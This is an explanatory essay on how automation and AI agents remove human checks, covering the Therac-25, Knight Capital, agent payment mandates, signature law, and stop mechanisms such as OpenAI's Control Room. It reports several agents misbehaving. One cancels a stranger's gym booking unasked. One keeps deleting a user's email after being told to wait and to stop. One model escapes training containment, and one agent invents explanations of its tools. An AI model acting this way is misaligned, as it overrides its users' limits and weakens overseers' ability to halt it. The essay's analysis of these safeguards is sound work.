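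Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff looked for weaknesses by listing the firm's existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They concluded that Knight complied. This method could not show whether a control was missing, and the staff did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders.

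### Warnings that looked like routine trouble

The first warning about the Therac-25 came in June 1985, when a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an unspread beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. Later that year, a woman in Yakima developed striped burns. Staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes and found that they did not.

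The machine's readings and error messages did little to alert operators. Its sensors could not accurately measure so strong a beam and showed a dose that was too low. In Tyler, the console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the operator pressed the key to continue, as she normally did after a pause. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After long experience with such messages, operators had come to assume they were harmless.

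From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the router and the disused function. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had an hour and a half to act. Staff did not generally read these messages because nobody had set them up as alerts.

Pittsburgh had no comparable alarm. The children who died were seriously ill, and some of them would have died under any system, so researchers saw the increase only when they compared the two periods. A lost check is therefore much harder to detect in a hospital than at a brokerage, where losses appear in an account within minutes.

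### Whether automation was still better

None of these cases is a good argument for returning to manual work. The Therac-25 was more compact than its predecessor, and its higher energy could spare more healthy tissue above a deep tumour. The Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients with it before the first accident there. The machine could have offered these benefits with interlocks, and the changes the FDA approved in 1987 included an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam.

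Hospital software probably does more good than harm, though the evidence is uneven. Koppel (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, cites early studies that found 17% to 81% fewer medication errors, but notes that most of them counted potential errors, not actual harm. Managed Care's *Can Computers ‘Do No Harm’?* quotes a US government analyst who sees compelling evidence of a benefit and cites a review in which information systems were involved in fewer than 1% of reported errors. That figure may be too low, since a nurse who misses a wrong dose because nobody discussed it with the doctor is unlikely to report a computer error.

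Automated trading speeds up execution and lowers some costs, according to the SEC. Slowing it to a clerk's pace would restore the old protection but lose the advantage of speed. The SEC therefore allowed fast trading to continue and required separate limits on orders.

Such replacements can weaken over time. In *The Therac-25*, which revisits the accidents thirty years later, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still fit. Such a backup may no longer be independent, since one programming error could disable both the machine's normal controls and the device meant to stop it.

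## What changes when agents book, pay and sign through software

The Therac-20's software had a dangerous fault, but the machine's hardware kept it from causing harm. Similarly, a fault in a booking system can stay harmless because the person or screen that takes the booking applies a rule that the software behind it does not.

Suppose a gym takes bookings at its front desk. Members may book up to two weeks ahead and may cancel only their own places. The clerk knows both rules, so the computer only has to store a list of names. Then the gym adds an app. It shows members only the next two weeks and puts a cancel button only beside their own bookings. Nobody can break either rule by tapping the screen, and a manager who tried the app would conclude that both rules work.

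When a member taps the button to cancel a booking, the app sends a short request, such as "cancel reservation 5821", through an API to the server, the computer that stores the bookings. The server should check who sent the request (authentication) and whether that person may cancel that reservation (authorisation). If the programmers skipped the second check because the app never displays a stranger's booking, only the app's display prevents members from cancelling other people's reservations. Someone who sends the request without the app can then cancel a stranger's reservation 5822 as well. A web form can have the same gap if its menu stops at ten tickets but the server would accept an order for a thousand.

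Programmers make this mistake often. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, put missing checks of this kind first in its 2019 and 2023 lists of API risks. The mistake used to matter less with gym members, because few of them can write such requests by hand, and fewer would bother for a place in an exercise class. Effort protected Surden's paper court files in the same way. An agent can send API requests as easily as a person can tap a screen.

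### The gym waitlist

On 10 August 2026, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported that an agent had found gaps like these in a real gym's booking system. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest retelling. The agent's user, whom the ABC calls Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He was running OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent, on Anthropic's Claude. He asked it to book him into a popular class, and it found it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

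Andrew was also fourth on a waitlist, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations by trying it on the person in first place, and that the cancellation "actually went through", which left Andrew third. He told the agent to undo the change, but it could not. According to the agent, the server blocked members from booking or joining a waitlist for someone else, but not from cancelling someone else's reservation. The person it had removed would have to rejoin at the back of the waitlist.

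The server thus checked who was booking but apparently not how far ahead, and it let anyone cancel anyone else's booking. After the cancellation, the agent could not put the member back in the class, because the rule that stops strangers from signing members up also applied to the agent.

Almost everything known about the incident comes from Andrew and his agent's messages. The company behind the booking software told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, Anthropic did not respond, and nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place. The claim that a check was missing comes from the agent, and agents have invented explanations of their tools before, as the GPT-5 vending agent did with its Amazon script. The server's log would show whether the claim is right. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* adds that stories of agents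 going too far also advertise that the technology works, which is another reason for suspicion. Still, this kind of flaw is common, and agents overstep in controlled tests too. The Next Web cites 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute logged across 122 test runs.

Accounts also differ on the order of events. The Next Web, following the ABC, puts the first cancellation before Andrew's question about the waitlist. TechSpot and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) put it afterwards. The order affects how much blame Andrew deserves. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had asked for something that no legitimate feature of the system could do. That objection is stronger if the question came first, but even then, Andrew had asked whether a move was possible, which a clerk could have answered without changing the list.

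The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, published a statement the next day. The statement relies on the ABC's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the incident. ASD (2026) classes the removal as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. It advises individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a human review and approve their actions, particularly where these may affect other users.

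The advice about low-risk tasks would have done little to help Andrew, since booking a gym class sounds low-risk. Review would have helped if it had come before the cancellation. The agent didn't seek permission before removing a stranger from a list, although it was able to wait for approval. When Andrew later asked it to report the flaw to the software provider, it drafted an email and sent him the draft to sign off.

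Engadget fairly asks whether Andrew was supposed to request a gym class "without hacking anything". Graham Barlow, a writer at TechRadar, now ends every agent prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. This instruction restates the limits that an app's screen places on its users. It may restrain Barlow's agent, but the gym can't control what its members tell their agents, so its server needs to enforce those limits.

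### Whether a front desk would have stopped it

A clerk would very probably have stopped the cancellation. Anyone asking at the desk to have the first person taken off the list would have to explain why, and wanting a higher place is not a good reason. Andrew might also have been too embarrassed to ask. A caller could pretend to be the person in first place, but would have to know that person's name and lie to a member of staff over a gym class.

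It is less certain that a clerk would have enforced the booking window, since clerks do favours for regulars and may well pencil in a customer they like for November. The server made no exceptions to the rules it had. The agent that used one gap could not get past the checks on booking and joining, and flattery or a forged document would not have changed that. Clerks' kindness is hard to separate from their gullibility, so a gym that moves its rules to the server loses some of both.

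A clerk also slows the process. Cancelling a whole waitlist by telephone would take many calls, each with a different lie, whereas an agent could send every request through software within seconds.

The desk's clearest advantage was that mistakes were easier to fix. A clerk who had removed the wrong person could write the name back at the top, because staff can decide the order of the list. The API let the agent add people only at the end. The gym's staff could perhaps still have corrected the list if somebody had asked.

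The agent was able to give Andrew the exact identifier of the member it had removed, a record that rubbing a name off a paper list would not have left. A gym with that identifier and the member's old position could offer an "undo" that quickly restores both, but somebody would have to build it first. A start-up called Arcade sells another kind of protection, a layer outside the agent that checks each request against what the agent's user is allowed to do. Such a layer could have compared the stranger's identifier with Andrew's and blocked the request, even if the gym's programmers had forgotten to include that check.

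The clerk also worked for the gym, so a member who lost a place through a clerk's mistake knew whom to complain to. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the firm Thomsons, told the ABC that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. He said liability might fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model or the operator of the booking system, and called the question an unknown area of Australian law.

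### Replacing the buyer's click with a signed permission

A person buying something on a website can check the order one last time before clicking "buy" to consent to it. Anthropic kept both the check and the consent when it withheld a payment interface from Claudius. New payment schemes for agents also require consent, but they can let the buyer give it earlier, by approving a set of conditions before there is an order to check.

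Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called mandates. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. If someone alters the text, the code no longer matches. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods. The payment mandate shows that the agent may pay for them. It goes to the company that holds the buyer's payment details (the credential provider), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

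When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs a record of it. The agent then drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for that basket. The buyer sees both on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model, and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the basket and takes the payment. A hash, a short code computed from the merchant's record, ties both mandates to that basket, so the agent cannot get approval for coffee and then buy a games console. The buyer still sees the finished order, and loses little compared with an ordinary website.

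More changes when the buyer is absent. Worldline, a payments company, gives the example of a customer who wants a new pair of trainers from a shop called SneakerWorld as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday, provided they cost less than €250. Under the current version of the protocol, as AP2's *Flow Examples* sets it out, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain conditions but no basket: this shop, these shoes, under €250.
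2. The trusted surface shows the conditions to the customer, who approves and signs them. The mandates name the agent's own key, so that another program cannot use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The customer leaves. On Tuesday the agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of it.
4. The agent completes "closed" mandates for this basket and signs them with its own key.
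5. The credential provider compares the payment with the customer's conditions and issues a token.
6. The merchant compares the basket with the conditions, then takes the payment.
7. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary code must compare the price with the spending limit, even if the merchant otherwise uses a language model to deal with customers. This is an improvement on the *Wall Street Journal* machine, whose two agents accepted forged board minutes as real. A forged document might still lead a shopping agent to try to buy a €400 pair of shoes, but the code would reject the purchase because the price exceeds the €250 limit.

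### What the permission covers

Eco, a payments company, lists allowed merchants and acceptable items among the conditions a buyer can sign. Such conditions could have stopped several of the purchases agents made in 2025 and 2026. A signed mandate for snacks under $80 would have excluded the newsroom's PlayStation on price and the betta fish on item type.

The order for 120 eggs is harder to rule out with a signed condition, because eggs are a sensible, cheap purchase for a café and come from a sensible supplier. A signed condition stops every order that breaks it, but it only covers mistakes that someone foresaw, and here the buyer would have to think of the missing stove before signing. A person who looks at the finished order can find 120 eggs odd without having predicted the mistake.

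A cashier might also find the eggs odd, or notice that an elderly customer buying $2,000 of gift cards is taking instructions over the phone. Some shops train cashiers to ask about this kind of gift card purchase. It is uncertain how often cashiers act on such suspicions, and self-checkout and online shopping had removed many cashiers before any agent had a payment card. So in most cases AP2 replaces the buyer's own final check rather than a cashier's, and only when the buyer is absent. A merchant who cannot tell whether an order meets the conditions can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the basket, but a merchant who wants the sale has little reason to do so when an order is merely strange.

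The agent also writes the conditions that later restrict it. If it has misunderstood the request, the open mandate will contain the same mistake, and the merchant and the credential provider will confirm that the purchase matches the mandate. The only independent check is the buyer reading what the trusted surface displays. In one variant of the protocol, the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key instead of the buyer's, and everyone else has to trust that the company obtained the buyer's consent.

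For a price limit to protect the buyer, the agent must also be unable to reuse the permission. If an agent used a mandate for one purchase of up to $80 with ten merchants before any of them replied, the buyer could lose up to $800 instead of $80. AP2 forbids this by requiring the agent to wait for a rejection before it presents an open mandate again. But AP2 relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, and the specification elsewhere describes that agent as "a potential attacker". If nobody else enforces the rule, the limit holds only as long as the program making the request follows it, as with the gym. The agent needs a token from a credential provider for each payment, so the provider could enforce the rule by recording which mandates the agent has already used.

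Visa relies more on the card network. Its Intelligent Commerce scheme, announced in April 2025, gives the agent a token in place of the card number. The cardholder sets spending limits and conditions, and Visa applies controls when the agent tries to pay. By June 2026 Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, an unofficial site about agent shopping. Visa can count every payment made with the token, so it is well placed to enforce a total budget. It is less well placed to judge what the agent buys. An ordinary card payment request carries the merchant's name and the amount but no list of goods, so $60 of eggs looks the same as $60 of coffee from the same wholesaler. Visa also collects information about what the cardholder asked the agent to do, which may help with this. AP2 leaves the check on the goods to the merchant, who knows exactly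 what is in the basket.

The two designs may come closer together. In May 2026, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a scheme Mastercard developed with Google, both went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. FIDO's working groups will standardise AP2 further.

Both designs leave a much better record than a click. In an AP2 dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the buyer approved, what the merchant offered and what the processor charged. This evidence can also count against the buyer. Someone who signed for "napkins, up to $200" will struggle to call a $190 order of napkins unauthorised, even if they would have rejected it at a glance. The specification leaves the handling of disputes to others, so a refund still depends on the merchant and the card's rules.

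Andon Market seems to combine a card with human approval. Accounts conflict on who approves Luna's purchases, but Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant ones. The accounts could both be right if small orders go straight through. That arrangement would resemble the newsroom's $80 threshold, and 1,000 toilet seat covers may have been too cheap to count as significant.

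### What a signature does besides prove consent

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *Consideration and Form* (1941) that formalities such as signing provide evidence and also make people stop and think before they commit themselves, an effect he called the cautionary function. Someone who has to sign a lease must at least open it, and has a reason to read it, because they will owe the rent. Many people sign without reading, but even then the other side usually has someone to hold to the agreement.

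American law has long allowed contracts to be made without a pause for human review. The Uniform Law Commission completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for instance when the person freely does something they know, or ought to know, will complete the deal. The drafters had simple ordering programs in mind, but their definition covers any automated means of acting without a person's review, which would include Luna.

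Section 14 does not make the program a party to the contract. The drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. When Luna orders stock with the company's card, Andon Labs is therefore likely to be bound, even if nobody there has seen the order. Someone is still liable, but no one has to pause and read the order before it is placed.

The section establishes only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law still governs its terms and whether a party can get out of it. When the vending agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, the customer presumably knew it was a mistake, and courts often release a party from a mistake that the other side knew about. A shop might have more trouble getting out of a sale to a customer who accepted a plausible discount in good faith. That contract could exist as soon as the agent agreed to the sale.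 If the person who buys stock for the shop then refused to buy the goods, the shop would save the purchase price but might breach its promise to the customer.

Section 10 of the Act also protects people who make errors when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided that the customer reports it promptly, deals with the goods properly and has not benefited from them. This encourages sellers to show a confirmation screen, which makes human customers pause before they buy. The rule gives no such right to the operator of an agent that orders 100 instead of 10.

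The European Union's rule looks stricter. Its 2014 regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, defines a signatory as a natural person (a human being), so an agent cannot be one. Companies use an electronic seal instead, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has changed it since. An agent could apply its company's seal automatically, but a seal does not have the same legal effect as a handwritten signature, whereas a qualified electronic signature, the most secure kind, does.

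The EU definition of a signatory stops an agent only where something else requires a signature. The regulation leaves contract formation to national law, and Swedish law requires no particular form for most contracts. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* reports that Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, signed a three-year electricity contract. If Mona accepted it with a click or an email, Mona was not a signatory under the EU definition, but Andon Labs could still have to pay for the full three years. The police permit needed no human signature either.

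People can also remove this protection themselves. An advanced electronic signature, the level below a qualified one, must use a key that the signer can keep under their sole control. A manager who gives an agent the code for that key defeats the purpose of the rule, and the signed document looks the same as if the manager had read every page.

Software could still improve on pen and paper. It can record the exact text the parties agreed to and when they agreed, and reveal any later change. An operator can also limit what an agent may accept. A rule that sent every contract lasting more than a year to a person would have caught the electricity contract and let the bread orders through. Reversing a contract is harder to automate than reversing a gym booking, because the other party has rights too. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but a café buying for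 its business usually cannot.

### The lease on the San Francisco shop

Andon Market's lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). If the rent stays the same, the total is $270,000. Luna received $100,000 to run the whole business, so a landlord had good reason to want someone else to be responsible for the rent.

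Moneywise quotes Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs as saying, "We did have to sign the lease." He said Luna otherwise had full autonomy. PYMNTS reports that Luna later claimed to have signed the lease. It also reports that the law required a human notary. California leases are generally valid without a notary, so the requirement may have concerned something else, such as recording the lease with the county.

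The tenant had to be a person or a company, because software can't owe rent, but that alone does not mean a human had to sign. California has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, so an agent might be able to accept a lease on behalf of the company that runs it. A landlord can still refuse such a tenant, and one who stands to lose $270,000 probably would. The human signature may therefore last longer for leases than for electricity, even if the law never changes, because landlords want it.

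Axel Backlund told Good Morning America that the founders signed the lease before they gave Luna its instructions, so the signature did not check any of Luna's decisions. If Luna tried to rent a second shop, signing would become a check, because somebody at Andon Labs would see the address, the rent and the length of the lease before the company owed anything, and could refuse.

When Andon Labs sent the agent Mona the lease for its café in Stockholm, Mona drew up a prioritized list of tasks, including landlord approvals and the deadline for a $13,000 deposit, PYMNTS reports. An agent may well read a long contract more carefully than a busy founder does. But Mona read the lease after the company had signed it, so it could only flag a bad clause as something to deal with. If an agent read the next lease before the founders signed it, they would have more warning, but they might also be tempted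 to rely on its summary instead of reading the lease themselves.

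## Physical access as a way to stop an agent

An agent that orders, pays and accepts contracts through software still runs on a computer, and a person next to that computer can cut its power. This protection is mostly incidental, because few people choose to run an agent at home so that they can unplug it. Requiring physical access can also keep people and programs out, since nobody can flip an ordinary wall switch over the internet.

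### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, the program behind the gym waitlist incident, on a Mac mini desktop computer. She asked the agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She posted a screenshot of its commands, which Willison (2026) reproduces. One command contains a note about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.

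Yue was following this on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", meaning she shut down the programs on that computer.

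Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue. TechCrunch could not verify it independently, according to the copy of its article in Powered by AI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. The best outside support is that the program's developers changed it within days to recognise all three of Yue's orders, almost word for word, as OpenClaw's release notes and code show. The change doesn't prove she lost any email for good. The commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

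### Why her messages failed

Two separate protections failed. The first was Yue's instruction to wait. Yue said it had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. Compaction removed her instruction. The instruction was only text for the model to read, whereas Claudius could not buy anything alone because it had no payment interface.

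The second was the order to stop. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the program had previously ended a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have worked. None of Yue's four messages was on that list, which may explain why they failed, but this is an inference because it is not known which version she was running.

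OpenClaw passes any other message to the model as text. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* describes the current default, in which the text reaches the model at the next break in its work and is meant to guide the run, not end it. Whether the agent stops depends on how the model interprets the message. Developers who write a list of stop phrases have to guess what a frightened person will type. OpenClaw's current list is much longer and includes all three of Yue's orders. It no longer includes "wait", perhaps because people often say that without wanting to cancel anything.

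The keyboard worked because an operating system can end a program regardless of what the language model outputs. The model may well have been running on a company's servers, with only the scaffolding on the Mac mini, but ending the scaffolding was enough because the model couldn't delete email without it.

Yue needed control of the computer, and being in the room was one way to get it. If she had set up remote access beforehand, she could probably have ended the same programs from her phone. She might also have used the phone to revoke the agent's access to her email account. Unlike pulling out a plug, both methods require a working connection and some preparation, or at least a clear head.

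### Rented servers, copies and schedules

Many agents run on rented servers. The customer usually doesn't know which building the server is in, and guards would not let them in anyway, so they have to stop the agent by logging in to the rental company's website and shutting down the server. For someone who has practised, this may be quicker than running through a house to reach a Mac mini, but a customer who has lost the password has no other way to stop the agent.

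An agent can also run in several places at once. Since February 2026, agents in OpenClaw have been able to start helpers that start helpers of their own. OpenClaw's "/stop" command ends a run and its helpers, but it doesn't stop the Gateway, the underlying program that connects the agent to its chats and tools. All Things How warns that users often confuse stopping a run with stopping the Gateway, and that a second Gateway may still be active after the first has stopped. Cutting the power to a computer stops every copy on it but doesn't affect copies on other computers, so an operator with several machines needs a list of them before anything goes wrong.

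Scheduled agents pose a different problem because they may start again after someone switches them off. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, can run jobs at set times, but only while the user's computer is awake and the app is open. Willison called this an important limitation and hoped for a version that runs on Anthropic's servers. The limitation also lets anyone halt the agent's scheduled work by closing a laptop, and a server version would remove that incidental control.

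Closing the laptop only postpones an agent's work. Cowork runs a missed job as soon as the computer wakes up. In a September 2026 version of OpenClaw, some interrupted tasks also resume after a restart, according to its *Release notes*. Anyone who unplugs a misbehaving agent should delete the task or remove the agent's access before turning the computer back on.

Pausing an automated system as a precaution can cause damage when the pause ends. At OpenAI, a protective mechanism once paused part of the system that assigned computers to its models. Other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and disabled several of the programs serving the models. The disruption lasted about half an hour.

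### OpenAI's Control Room

A company with thousands of jobs running across many buildings can't rely on someone reaching the right plug. OpenAI announced a replacement in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

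1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

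The 35-second delay occurs because the permission check uses stored answers that can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

Every copy of an agent has to return to the same place for its next piece of text, so blocking it there works even when no one knows where the job is running. OpenAI can build this kind of central stop because it owns the computers that run its models. A small business that rents a model can do something similar by cancelling the key its agents use to reach the model, although this stops every agent that shares the key. A business that runs a freely available model on its own machines has to build its own central stop.

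Control Room stops the model from producing text, but programs the model has already started may keep running. A note in one of the commands on Yue's screen mentioned looping until everything old was gone. If that loop was part of a script already running on the Mac mini, it could have kept trashing email without further output from the model. Shutting down the computer's programs stopped both the model and any such script. It can't recall an instruction that has already left the computer, however. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the guide to another agent program's emergency phrase, lists network requests already sent among its limitations.

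A central stop can also fail, and OpenAI has planned for this. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. The company had reason to worry about relying on one system. On 11 December 2024, an internal change disrupted all of its services, and the last took more than four hours to recover fully, OpenAI reported at the time. According to BestHub, engineers could not quickly reverse the change because they would normally have done so through the control system it had overloaded.

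OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's wider precautions. During research, OpenAI trains models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

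If Control Room works as described, it would have removed nearly all of those two and a half hours, but it can't shorten the time before the alert. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the alert takes the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds make up about 2% of the total, so an instant stop would save little time. Some mistakes, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, are over before Control Room or a person already at the keyboard is likely to act.

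### What a touch proves

A system can also require someone to be physically present before it starts something. A hardware security key is a small device that people use to log in to websites. It holds a secret code that never leaves the device. When someone logs in, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it with the secret code to prove its identity. Before signing, the device usually waits for a person to touch it, which neither an agent nor a remote program with a stolen password can do.

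WebAuthn, the technical standard that browsers use for these keys, calls this a test of user presence. User verification is a separate test, which also requires the device to check something like a PIN or a fingerprint. The signed reply contains a yes-or-no value for each test. A touch alone therefore shows that somebody was there, but not who it was.

Touching a security key shows little about what the person understood. Most keys have no screen, only a light that blinks when the key needs to be touched. Suppose Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, had needed a barista to touch a key each time it logged in to a wholesaler. The barista would have known that Mona was logging in, but not that it was about to order 6,000 napkins. Websites also tend to keep a user logged in for hours or weeks, so one touch in the morning could cover every order that day.

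An operator could ask for a new touch before each payment and show the amount and the goods on a separate screen, much as AP2 does with its trusted surface. The touch would then be better evidence that the person approved that payment, provided that the screen is accurate and the person reads it. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. All the required staff were present and approved the transfer on hardware devices, but the website they were working from showed them a different, routine transaction.

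### Closing the breakers by hand

Power companies and factories have relied on both roles of physical access for much longer. Many industrial controllers have a physical key switch that, in one position, prevents anyone from reprogramming them remotely. The protection depends on staff turning the key back after maintenance. At a Saudi petrochemical plant that attackers broke into in 2017, staff had left the safety controllers' switches in the position that allowed changes.

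The best-known case of manual operation as a fallback comes from Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, attackers who had broken into the computers of three regional electricity companies opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not take back control. The attackers also disabled equipment that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so staff could not close the breakers again remotely.

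The companies instead sent crews to the substations to switch the equipment to manual operation and close the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. A breaker under local control no longer responds to the control room, so a person standing beside it can restore the supply and shut out a remote intruder at the same time.

This worked because the breakers still had hand controls and the crews still knew how to use them. A more modern grid might have had fewer hand controls and fewer people who could work them. In 2019 the US Congress passed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which set up a programme to study whether non-digital devices and manual controls could protect the most important parts of the American grid. Engineers had kept hand controls for maintenance or had never replaced them, and Congress was now considering them as a defence.

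Manual operation also takes a lot of labor. The Ukrainian companies went without much of their automation for months, and staff at the substations did the work that software had done from a control room. The hand controls shortened the blackout but did not prevent it, because the attack took minutes and the repairs took hours.

### When stopping does harm

Unlike the Ukrainian crews, who were restoring a service, a person who unplugs an agent interrupts one. This hardly mattered for Yue's inbox, because email can wait to be sorted. Some other processes can't stop safely at an arbitrary moment. A chemical reactor, for example, may overheat if someone cuts the power to its cooling pumps. Even a small laboratory motor may not stop immediately. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, part of the guide to a program that controls such motors, explains that the stop command runs before any queued instructions.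 But if the motor is already moving to a set position, it finishes the move first.

OpenAI can let its research jobs halt whenever Control Room fails because halting an experiment mainly wastes time and money. A hospital or a power company could not accept the same rule for everything it runs. Its engineers have to decide in advance which state is safe and who will do the work while the software is off.

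The San Francisco shop had not made that second decision when Luna went offline and the clerk could not sell two mugs. Switching Luna off to stop a bad order would also have stopped sales, which is a reason to hesitate. A cash box, a price list and permission to use them would have let the clerk keep the shop open without Luna.

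## What changes when robots do the handling

A shop staffed only by robots has no clerk to take over with a cash box when the software fails. Companies have begun testing such shops, and the longest public test so far took place in Shanghai in November 2026.

### A 24-hour shift in Shanghai

On 2 November, six humanoid robots started a 24-hour shift in a convenience store open to ordinary customers. Their maker, AgiBot, which ships more humanoids than any other company, gave each robot a job and streamed the whole shift live. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), participants asked the robots to tell sugar-free cola from regular cola, put obstacles in their way, and shook a container while a robot tried to pick food out of it.

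The robots completed 1,730 tasks, and AgiBot judged each robot as if it were an employee on probation. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) gives the results:

| Robot's job | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | Passed, with the best customer rating |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 | Passed, despite surges and sudden cancellations |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 | Failed: seldom took the initiative and fell behind the shop's pace |
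| Making coffee | 147 | Passed |
| Clearing tables | 128 | Failed: left its route and wandered out of the shop |
| Serving hot food | 126 | Passed, but sometimes dropped corn cobs |

Greetings, which don't involve moving stock, made up 39% of the tasks. The restocking robot, whose job is closest to what people do for Claudius and Luna, was one of the two that failed. However, *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that it noticed when a visitor swapped packs of chewing gum and put them back. The cleaning robot threw away a customer's food as rubbish. It left the shop during the night, after it came across a full bin.

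It is unclear how much people helped the robots. AgiBot said it was tracking how often a human had to take over, but the totals it released count finished tasks, not takeovers. 新智元 writes that the robots had no human manager beside them from 10 p.m. to 6:55 a.m., but also that technical experts were on hand as "mentors" during the challenge. Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) cautions that a livestream does not establish that each robot can work without human help. TechSpot adds that nobody has disclosed whether the robots stopped for charging or maintenance.

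Many demonstrations in the industry still rely on engineers who can take over or steer the robot from behind the scenes, according to 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026). The Shanghai test was supposed to run without on-site manual adjustment. Ren Guanghui, a vice president at AgiBot's research centre, acknowledged that early on some orders failed, some order records did not update, and robots got in each other's way.

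### How far robots have come

Progress has still been quick. In October 2025, Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, a test in which language models steered a robot vacuum cleaner through office errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people using the same controls averaged 95%.

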